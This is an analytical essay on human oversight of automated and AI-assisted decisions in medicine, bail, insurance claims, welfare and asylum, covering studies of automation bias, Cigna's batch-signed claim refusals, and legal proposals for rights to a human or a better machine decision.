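Only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on the software, and only slightly. If the software had been wrong 5% of the time and these radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have raised the error rate to 19.5%. They might have behaved differently, though, because after months with a reliable tool, people probably reverse fewer of its correct suggestions but may also catch fewer of its mistakes. Experts also disagree about how to rate mammograms, so some of the "wrong" answers in the third column may have been defensible.

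A more recent study of autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a similar pattern. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Reviewers with those rates would be more accurate than the software alone only if it was wrong nearly half the time or more. The clinicians also tended to feel more confident when using the software, whether or not it was right.

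Automation bias was much rarer in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38, so the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the experts' estimates less accurate when they did switch.

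### Following the advice that fits

Some reviewers follow a machine's advice only when it agrees with their prejudices, which researchers call selective adherence. Reviewers with automation bias defer to the machine regardless of whom the advice is about. To distinguish the two, an employer could give reviewers the same wrong recommendation about two applicants who differ only in name. A reviewer with automation bias would accept both recommendations, while one who adheres selectively would accept one and question the other.

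The overall error rate can hide selective adherence. If equal numbers of German and Italian applicants are wrongly refused, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the German cases and 20% of the Italian ones corrects 40% overall, the same share as a reviewer who corrects 40% in each group.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

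About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, as the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

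The recommendations still influenced who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not against Italians.

The evidence for selective adherence in this study is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But they found that people's own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. The AI seems to have neither strengthened nor suppressed the professionals' existing biases. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

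Another hiring experiment found much more deference. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a study by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time (the highest figure, not the average), even when the bias was only moderate. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that without AI, people chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates. The Italian and German professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, which may have made them more independent. In both experiments, however, a biased AI led people to make biased choices that they wouldn't have made alone.

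### A risk score in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, on officials making real decisions. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The assessment uses the person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risk of a new crime or a missed court date, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

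*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of a trial of a risk assessment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of the hearings and gave the commissioner the assessment only in those. Seeing it moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Of the people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not.

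But this had no measurable effect on outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of the cases with the score and 27% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. They suggest the likely reasons are that the score did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people, and that bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about one person in twenty.

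The commissioners may also have used the score mainly to settle doubtful cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in bail. The official called the decision "a close call" and chose to "go along with" the assessment, which meant releasing him on a signature. If a score changes only decisions that could reasonably have gone either way, it is unlikely to change the results much.

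*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the officials' decisions with the score's recommendations, using interim data from 1,891 cases. Officials disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had, but seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse, because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The researchers got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide from the same information.

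These officials therefore did better than the software they would have been overseeing, which is a reason to reserve such decisions for people. The comparison is now dated, though, because Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. Llama 3 also saw only the data behind the score, while the officials heard from the prosecution and the defence as well.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a broader review of American risk scores, reached similar conclusions. It found that the scores have had at most modest effects, that judges often override them, and that there is no evidence so far of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score decreased over time, even as judges got used to it.

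However, frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. One study in the review covered 62 judges, all free to disagree with the algorithm, and found that some made better decisions than it did. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which barely predict misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the score led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which may be an example of selective adherence.

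### Doctors and language models

Language models explain their answers fluently and can cite sources, which gives a reviewer more to check but also more to be persuaded by. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and sources given by an assistant called CORA and could change their own answers.

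With the assistant's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

The doctors did less well as a check on the assistant. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. Doctors kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no source supporting CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

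These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves. A doctor already convinced by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the study doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. But the result gives offices reason to doubt that citations make review reliable. A reviewer may check that a source exists and seems relevant, and so become more confident in a wrong answer.

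Chanda and colleagues' figures also imply that CORA alone answered about 87.5% of a large subset of the questions correctly, so doctors using CORA probably did slightly worse than it would have done alone. Randomised trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three, from 2024, 2025 and 2026. AI improved doctors' performance in the two later trials, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of the three.

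Written test cases put the doctor at a disadvantage because they give the model all the relevant information. A real patient may mention a new medicine only when the doctor asks, or look much sicker than the notes suggest. These tests therefore leave out much of what a human reviewer could add.

The models are also improving. The doctors worked with a version of CORA that used Llama 4. A version that used GPT-5, which is no longer the best model, answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. At an error rate of 7%, a reviewer would have to be more than 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one for review to improve accuracy.

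Doctors do not always defer to language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors had evidently not just copied the chatbot, but the result also suggests that it changed their decisions very little.

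### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Unlike participants in experiments, reviewers in real institutions do not always look at each case. The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign refusals without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

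Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that the company accepted for the diagnosis listed. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a doctor, who signed refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took ten seconds.

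Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone looking at the patient's records.

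Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. Cigna (2023) also said that the software, which matches codes, was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The company said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

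These points have some weight. Matching codes is a simple task, and the software may have been right about most of the claims, though nobody has published its error rate. But a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds can't correct the software's mistakes or add new ones. In the model, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the review leaves the error rate unchanged. The doctor's signature did nothing for the patient, though in Cigna's view it satisfied a legal requirement.

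The time a real review takes helps to explain this. Internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a follow-up investigation that PNHP republished. At that pace, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Some of Cigna's medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job even in four minutes. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and that the system had saved billions of dollars.

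The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued the company in federal court in California. They argue that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The outcome could depend on what the reviewers actually did, which also decided the Uber drivers' appeal in Amsterdam.

California has since passed a stricter law, SB 1120, which took effect in 2025. It forbids insurers to let software refuse care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The duty to consider the patient's history is the important part, because doctors had already signed Cigna's refusals. Regulators could enforce that duty with the kind of records that exposed PxDx. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they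 had cleared, and a regulator that demanded such scorecards could find a 1.2-second review without waiting for a patient to complain.

### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules like these wrongly assume people can reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. In Green's view, most research suggests they cannot. Green also argues that the rules give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed tools, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm those tools cause.

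The first part of this argument is too sweeping, given later evidence that the officials in Dane County did better than the score and some of the 62 judges did better than an algorithm. The second part is more persuasive. Suppose a council would never buy a fraud detector that is wrong about 20% of the cases it decides, but the vendor promises that an official will check each one. If the official corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and reverses 3% of the right ones, as in the first example, the error rate falls to 14.4%, and the council can report that its staff catch hundreds of mistakes. But if officials working without the detector had been wrong only 10% of the time, buying it has made the council's decisions worse. Evaluations of oversight should therefore compare reviewed decisions with the office's earlier decisions, as well as with those of the unchecked tool.

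Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that reviewers take on responsibility without gaining power. The company decides which cases they see, how long they have and which boxes they can tick. Clyde also argues that an organisation with enough people to review decisions properly wouldn't need the automation. This goes too far, since an organisation can automate its approvals and have people study the refusals. But Cigna's doctors saw only refusals and still didn't study them, so giving reviewers the right cases is not enough unless the organisation also pays for the time to study them.

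### What makes review better

Defenders of oversight can point to people who do it well. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Employers can change the last two, so poor review isn't inevitable.

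Explanations are the most popular remedy and have the most disappointing record. In one study that *AI Consilium* summarises, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not solve the problem. In another, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation may help people who know enough to find the flaw in it, but it may only reassure others.

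Training looks more promising. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they also learn how such models work and fail. Feedback could also help, because without it a reviewer who reverses too many correct decisions has no way of noticing. The HR and banking professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

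More time probably helps too, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect. In the pathology experiment, people under time pressure gave in to wrong advice no more often than people who were not.

Another option is to have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the machine's. This doesn't fully prevent them from deferring to the machine, since the doctors in the CORA study worked this way and still gave up 23 right answers. But it produces a record of every disagreement, so the office can send the disputed cases to a second person, who sees both answers but doesn't know which came from the software.

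Suppose the office with 10,000 applications does this. The first reviewer disagrees with the software in 485 cases and is right in 200 of them. The second reviewer sides with the first in 90% of those 200 cases, and in 30% of the 285 cases where the software was right. The office corrects 180 mistakes and adds about 86, leaving about 406 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without any review and 585 with only the first reviewer. The second reviewer sees fewer than one case in twenty, but the first still has to decide all 10,000 independently, so the office saves none of the work it bought the software to avoid.

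## The proposal for a right to a better decision instead

If reviewers often fail to improve on the decisions of accurate software, an office may help people more by improving the software. Huq came close to this conclusion in 2020, finding no general justification for a right to a human decision and tentatively proposing a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The argument covers only decisions that governments make in large numbers, with plenty of past data for software to learn from, such as those on welfare and bail.

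A hypothetical case can test the proposal. A widow applies for help with her heating costs. The office's software checks her income, the size of her flat and last year's energy bill, and rejects her application because her income is €40 a month over the limit. Her adult son came home from hospital in October with severe burns, and the flat has to stay warm day and night while he recovers. The form has no field for such circumstances, although the law lets the office help people above the limit in cases of "exceptional hardship".

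### Why Huq rejects the usual grounds

One argument for a human decision is accuracy, since an official who knew about the son would probably have helped the widow. Huq replies that the law does not guarantee anyone a correct decision. Even proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal courts, allows some wrong convictions. People can reasonably expect a process that makes few mistakes overall, and Huq thinks software will often make fewer than humans on tasks that both can do. Mistakes that fall mostly on one racial group are a serious problem, but that can happen with officials too.

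Another argument for a right to a human decision is that people should take part in important decisions about them, even if this doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that meeting an official shows them more respect. In a busy welfare office, a stranger judges someone's life within minutes and may dislike them. The widow might prefer to type a description of her son's injuries than give it aloud in an open-plan office, like those where some Polish clerks interviewed the unemployed. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

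The widow's best argument is that she can supply a fact the software lacks. Huq answers that if the law set a fixed income limit without exceptions, the burns would be irrelevant and an official would have to refuse her too. If the law does make them relevant, Huq argues, the office should add a question to the form. That would help every family in the same position, whereas correcting one case at a time could let the office put off fixing the form.

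A right to review also attracts people who don't qualify. Huq pairs Catherine Taylor, the woman a background check wrongly flagged, with an imaginary Elizabeth Taylor. The software rightly refuses Elizabeth's claim, but she appeals and wins. Officials can't easily tell the two women apart, and the money that goes to Elizabeth is no longer available for someone in need.

People also want the state to give reasons and to judge them as individuals. Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Software does have reasons behind it, because its designers had reasons for choosing its data and goals. But this is little comfort to the widow, since the designers had no reason for leaving out burns and had probably never thought of them.

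Huq distinguishes prediction from blame when discussing individual judgement. Lawmakers require everyone to wear a seat belt because of statistics about the whole population, so statistics can also support a prediction about one person. But if a court punishes someone because similar people committed crimes, the punishment does little to deter crime, since obeying the law would not have protected that person from it.

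### What a well-calibrated decision would be

Statisticians call a program well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan should repay. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean software that, at a minimum, does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's common standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq leaves most of the detail for later work. People could enforce the right in court, and auditors would look for faults that affect many cases at once.

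Huq considers software unsuitable when there is too little past data, or when nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision is about. Critics have raised the second objection against programs that rate teachers. Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical element, at least for the foreseeable future.

These limits were technical, and the technology has changed. The programs Huq had in mind mostly made predictions from structured data. A current language model can read the widow's letter, compare it with earlier hardship decisions and write a reasoned recommendation. If technical limits are the only reason to have a person make a decision, every improvement in the software weakens that reason.

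Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses the argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and expects public opinion to move in the same direction. Some people wait years for an official to decide their case, and many might prefer an automated system. He thinks calls for human decisions may eventually fade, and that people may even start to claim a right to automated ones.

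Coglianese gives the example of eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have needed it are apparently more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. But people who trade often are likely to have more disputes and would return more often anyway. Unlike the widow, who has only one heating office, an unhappy eBay customer can also shop elsewhere.

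### Better at what

"Better" has several meanings in the evidence that machines make better decisions. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to letting people choose where to look. They found defective pipes at a much lower rate. Here the better method is the one that finds more defective pipes, and anyone can check the result by looking at the pipe.

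Huq also cites a study of people arrested for domestic violence, which estimated that relying on software instead of judges could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. "Better" here means fewer repeat offences. That clearly matters, but a judge may also have to consider whether a defendant will lose a job because of being jailed.

Huq also uses US federal sentencing as an example of what happens when people may depart from a formula. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities increased. Here "better" means more consistent. But if the guidelines were too harsh, judges who all followed them would have been consistently wrong. Huq accepts that differences between judges don't by themselves prove that a system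 is flawed.

Studies of probation officers use another measure, how well a risk tool predicts reoffending. Huq cites two in which officers' overrides made the tool's predictions less accurate. In the later Dane County results, however, officials made better decisions than the risk score would have produced.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) challenges the argument that machines must decide better because people decide so badly. Solove and Matsumi point out that a court can be right or wrong about whether someone committed a crime, but there is no correct length for a prison sentence. Software can predict reoffending, but it can't settle how much the risk of reoffending should count against the need for a fair punishment. If an office measures only the prediction, it may come to neglect everything else.

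The widow's case raises both kinds of question. There is a correct answer to whether her income is over the limit, but not to whether a burned son counts as exceptional hardship, or at least not one the office can look up. The office therefore has no obvious standard for calibrating the software on hardship. It could use its officials' past decisions, but then "accurate" would only mean "close to what officials would have decided". By that measure, the software could hardly be more accurate than the officials, though it might still be faster, cheaper and more consistent.

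Her case also shows a weakness in audits. An auditor who compares the software's decisions with the office's records will find an income over the limit and count the refusal as correct. A system can therefore pass every such audit while wrongly refusing everyone whose hardship nobody recorded.

### Ten thousand applications for heating

Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 200 of them qualify because of a hardship that the form does not cover. The software decides 99% of the other 9,800 cases correctly but refuses all 200, so it makes 298 mistakes. Officials would decide 95% of the ordinary cases and 80% of the unusual ones correctly, so they would make 530 mistakes. The software is therefore more accurate overall, even though it fails every applicant like the widow.

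The office then adds a question asking whether there is anything else it should know, and an official reads the file of everyone who answers. Of the 200 people with unusual hardships, 160 answer, and so do 440 others. The officials recognise 128 of the 160 hardships and make 22 mistakes in the other 440 cases. The total number of mistakes, including the software's mistakes in the remaining files, falls to 188, and officials have to read only 600 files.

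This supports both Huq's warning about Elizabeth Taylor and the case for review. If more than 3,200 ordinary applicants answered the question, the officials' additional mistakes would outnumber the hardships they recognised. The office would then do better to leave everything to the software, if the office counts all mistakes equally. It might not want to count them equally, since a cold flat could harm the widow's son more than an undeserved payment would harm the budget.

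The office could also have a language model read the answers. If the model recognised 90% of the hardships and matched the original software in ordinary cases, the office would make 154 mistakes, with no officials involved. These figures are invented, and a real office would have to test whether its model did that well. But the example shows that a right to a human decision combines two separate things. The widow needs a decision that takes her son's burns into account, and she may also want a person to make it.

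### What human judgement adds

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

The widow's case supports this view. Huq would add a question about burns to the form, but the next applicant may need heat for a home dialysis machine, and the one after that may have taken in a neighbour whose roof collapsed. However long the form becomes, someone will have a hardship that it doesn't cover, whereas a good official can see why a fact matters without having come across it before.

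In 2020 this was a strong reason to involve a person, because most software could use only the facts its designers had chosen. A language model can also respond to an unexpected fact in a letter. Someone who shares Binns's view could object that the model does this by generalising from its training texts. But officials learn from earlier cases too, and it isn't obvious that the widow would be worse off with a model that interpreted her letter correctly than with an official who did. The argument is a better reason to have forms and procedures that let people say something unexpected than to have a person decide.

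Another reason to prefer people, according to Solove and Matsumi, is that emotions can improve a decision. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, they treat emotions as part of ethical reasoning because emotions make people aware of what is important. An official who feels sorry for the widow may look harder for a lawful way to help her. But sympathy is unreliable, and the same official may do less for a man who needs help just as much but is rude on the phone.

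They also see some value in human inconsistency, because a biased program repeats its mistake wherever it is used. If one official refuses the widow, another might accept her next application, but a single program would probably refuse her again. This is an argument against relying on one decision-maker, so an office could partly answer it by using several independently built programs.

But Solove and Matsumi offer little support for having a person review a machine's decision. They doubt that people and machines work well together and describe an experiment with COMPAS, the program that Wisconsin judges may consult in sentencing. Participants received the warnings about its limits that the state's supreme court requires, but the warnings had no significant effect on their decisions. If moral judgement matters in a case, this is a reason to give the case to a person from the start.

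### A human right that doesn't depend on accuracy

Yuval Shany, a professor of law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends a right to a human decision for reasons that would still apply if the software improved. Shany's key concern in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* is the loss of human virtues such as empathy, solidarity and compassion when machines take over from people, which some people may find dehumanising. A related concern is that letting a machine make important decisions may suggest that machines rank above people, because someone with the power to decide another person's fate stands above that person. A right to opt out of a machine's decision, or to challenge the result before a human, reaffirms the person's status.

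Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. This is too dismissive, because many legal protections of dignity rest on what people in a particular society find degrading. A better objection to the argument about rank is that the software has no rank of its own. A government chose it and can switch it off, so the widow is still subject to the government's power, as she would be if an official had refused her.

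Shany concedes that many people may prefer to have a machine decide. That is a good reason not to ban machine decisions, but each person could still be allowed to choose, so that the widow could ask for a person even if her neighbour accepts the software's answer.

*Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) would apply such a right to consequential decisions, such as those on immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not to what appears in someone's social media feed. The right would also cover recommendations that people routinely follow, so an office could not avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the software suggests. The paper also notes that people might claim the opposite right. If AI gives better medical care than doctors, a patient could demand it under the existing right to the highest attainable standard of health.

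Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, also points to growing international acceptance of a right to a human decision. An African Union convention that includes the right took effect in June 2023, and a 2021 Chinese law lets people reject some decisions made only by machine. These laws differ on whether the right takes the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

Acceptance of this kind doesn't answer Huq's argument. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) gives three tests for a new human right: moral arguments, a practical problem that needs solving, and broad political support. It presents them mainly as a description of how lawmakers have justified new rights in the past. A right could pass all three and become law even if its moral arguments were weak.

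### A right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, take a position between the two sides. They want an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. They classify such rights by whether the law sets fixed rules or open standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or gives people substantive rights. For the widow, the four combinations might look like this:

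| | Fixed rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The office must answer her complaint within 30 days | The office must give her a fair chance to respond |
| Substance | The office must reverse a refusal that used the wrong income | The office must reverse an unreasonable refusal |

The rights in the first row would get her a reply, but the office could tell her again that her income is too high. The fixed substantive rule doesn't help either, because the office was right about her income. She needs the open standard in the last cell, under which burns can matter even though nobody listed them. That standard is also the hardest to apply consistently, so it would bring back some of the disagreement between decision-makers that worries Huq.

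A right to contest would also improve the audits. If 12 people complain in one winter that a medical condition forces them to heat their homes, the office learns of a gap it could not have found in its own records, and can add a question for everyone. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system but thinks testing the software directly is a better use of scarce resources. But complaints may be the only evidence of hardships that nobody recorded.

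### Who gets a person

When people must invoke a right themselves, some will find it easier than others. Huq expects wealth, social class and knowledge to influence who appeals. The widow, who spends her days changing dressings, may never write to the office, while a retired lawyer upstairs with a weaker claim sends three letters.

Human attention could then become a privilege. A bank might give its wealthy customers a personal manager and leave everyone else to a chatbot. A right to opt out could make this worse in government offices if officials spent most of their time on the people who are best at insisting on a human decision. Those people are also the most likely to get the software improved, but they would have much less reason to complain about it.

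AI care could also become a privilege if the software becomes much better than the staff. Wealthy patients may then pay for the best medical AI while poorer ones wait for an overworked doctor. The possible right to AI care that Shany raises would matter more to those poorer patients than a right to a human doctor.

An office can reduce the first problem by reviewing cases before anyone appeals. In the heating example, a sentence on the application form is enough to get the widow a review before the office refuses her. The office could also take answers by telephone and check whether poorer applicants are less likely to answer. This would cost more than an appeals desk, but much less than having officials decide all 10,000 cases.

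### Which purposes survive better machines

If software reliably made fewer mistakes than people, including in unusual cases, error correction would no longer justify a right to a human decision. Requiring an official to decide would leave more people wrongly refused. People would still need a way to add facts and have mistakes reversed, but a second program might handle these requests better than an official.

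Individual cases would still get attention mainly where people disagree about what a good decision is. Someone has to decide whether "exceptional hardship" includes a son's burns, and that can't be settled by measuring accuracy. But officials or judges could decide it in a few test cases and publish the result for software to apply to the rest. They would have to keep deciding test cases, because new kinds of hardship will keep appearing.

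Someone would also still have to be accountable for wrongful refusals, even if there were few of them, but that doesn't require a person to decide each case. A named official who chose the software, knows its error rate and can withdraw it is more responsible for the widow's refusal than a clerk who signed it without reading her file.

Dignity is largely independent of accuracy. If the widow feels degraded when a machine judges her need, a lower error rate will not change that. It is reasonable to let her choose an official and accept a somewhat higher risk of a wrong refusal, because she bears most of that risk herself. The same choice is harder to defend when others would bear the risk, as when a man wants a judge to decide on his release because he expects the judge to underestimate how dangerous he is.

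Human control of institutions depends even less on accuracy, because a program can apply a policy without mistakes while the people subject to the policy have no say in it.

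## What one human decision controls when AI does the surrounding work

A law can require that an official make every refusal and still leave that official little influence over what the office does. The official decides on a file that others have opened, sorted, investigated and summarised, under a policy someone else wrote. When colleagues did that work, people controlled every step, even if the law reserved only the final decision for an official. Software now does some of those steps, so what the official can change at the final decision matters more.

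### One asylum claim from intake to policy

The following case is invented, but governments already use several of the tools in it. A pharmacist applies for asylum in a country where only an official may refuse a claim. He says the police in his home town threatened him because he would not give them a list of his customers.

No law requires a human to handle the first step, intake. Software puts the pharmacist's claim in the standard queue because most applicants from his country are fleeing military service and their cases are simple. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, sorts visitors' applications with a similar tool. The tool can find routine applicants eligible before an officer makes the final decision, and it assigns the other files to officers by complexity. Only an officer can refuse a visa, and the system never recommends a refusal, according to an IRCC notice (2022). But the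 Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who were refused or waited for months often cannot tell whether the sorting affected them.

The asylum office can't investigate every story, so a second program scores the claims and sends those above 65 to investigators. The pharmacist's claim scores 58, so nobody contacts a former colleague, now living abroad, who saw the police threaten him. German tax offices use software in a similar way. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, explains that a risk program flags entries in tax returns and that staff should in principle work through only those flags.

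A language model then condenses the pharmacist's 50-page interview into a short, accurate summary. Another program drafts a refusal. According to the draft, his account is consistent but has no independent support.

The law requires a human only at this point. The official reads the whole transcript, the summary and the draft, thinks about them, and agrees. She has done everything a rule on meaningful involvement could require. The colleague's evidence is still missing because of a threshold she did not set. She could request an investigation, but for a score below 65 she would need a manager's approval, and she has 30 other files to finish that week.

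The law also requires a human to decide the appeal. A judge may order the inquiry that the office skipped, which could save the pharmacist, but the threshold would stay at 65 for everyone else.

At the end of the year, a model analyses the office's results for the minister. Its report shows that officials accepted 98% of the drafts and that claims scoring below 65 rarely succeeded. It lists three ways to save money, all of which raise the threshold. The law reserves this choice for the minister, who raises it to 70. But the low-scoring claims had failed partly because the existing threshold kept them from being investigated, so the evidence for raising the threshold was partly a result of the threshold itself.

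Every person in this story made a real decision, but software had already narrowed their options. Some of these tools might count as preparatory, which would exempt them from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

### What the British pilots found

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested two such tools on real asylum cases. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff who had AI summaries spent 23 minutes less on each interview transcript, a 32% reduction. These figures imply that they still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so they were evidently still reading. A second tool, which finds and summarises information about applicants' home countries, saved 37 minutes a case.

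Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tools. None of the staff interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision, though people may not notice this influence. The pilots were small, and specialists had first removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which made them slower to check.

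The summary tool went into regular use in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office kept flawed summaries away from caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Alex Norris (2026), replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If the pilot's error rate persisted, 50,000 interviews would produce 4,500 flawed summaries, and caseworkers would have to catch them through the reading that the tool is meant to speed up. EIN, a British immigration law site, reports a legal opinion that the two tools may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality.

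### A million decisions a year

Suppose an office makes a million decisions a year, and each reviewer works 1,600 hours and costs €60,000. The time spent on each decision then determines how many reviewers the office needs.

| Time per decision | Full-time reviewers | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1,875 | €112.50 |
| 10 minutes | 104 | €6.25 |
| 1 minute | 10 | €0.63 |
| 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna | 0.2 | €0.01 |

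Ten minutes is already short, given that the British staff needed 49 minutes for a transcript alone. An office that cuts its reviews from ten minutes to one saves 94 posts, or about €5.6 million a year, and every refusal still has an official's name on it. If a law requires a human decision but does not specify what the human must do, managers have a strong reason to make this cut.

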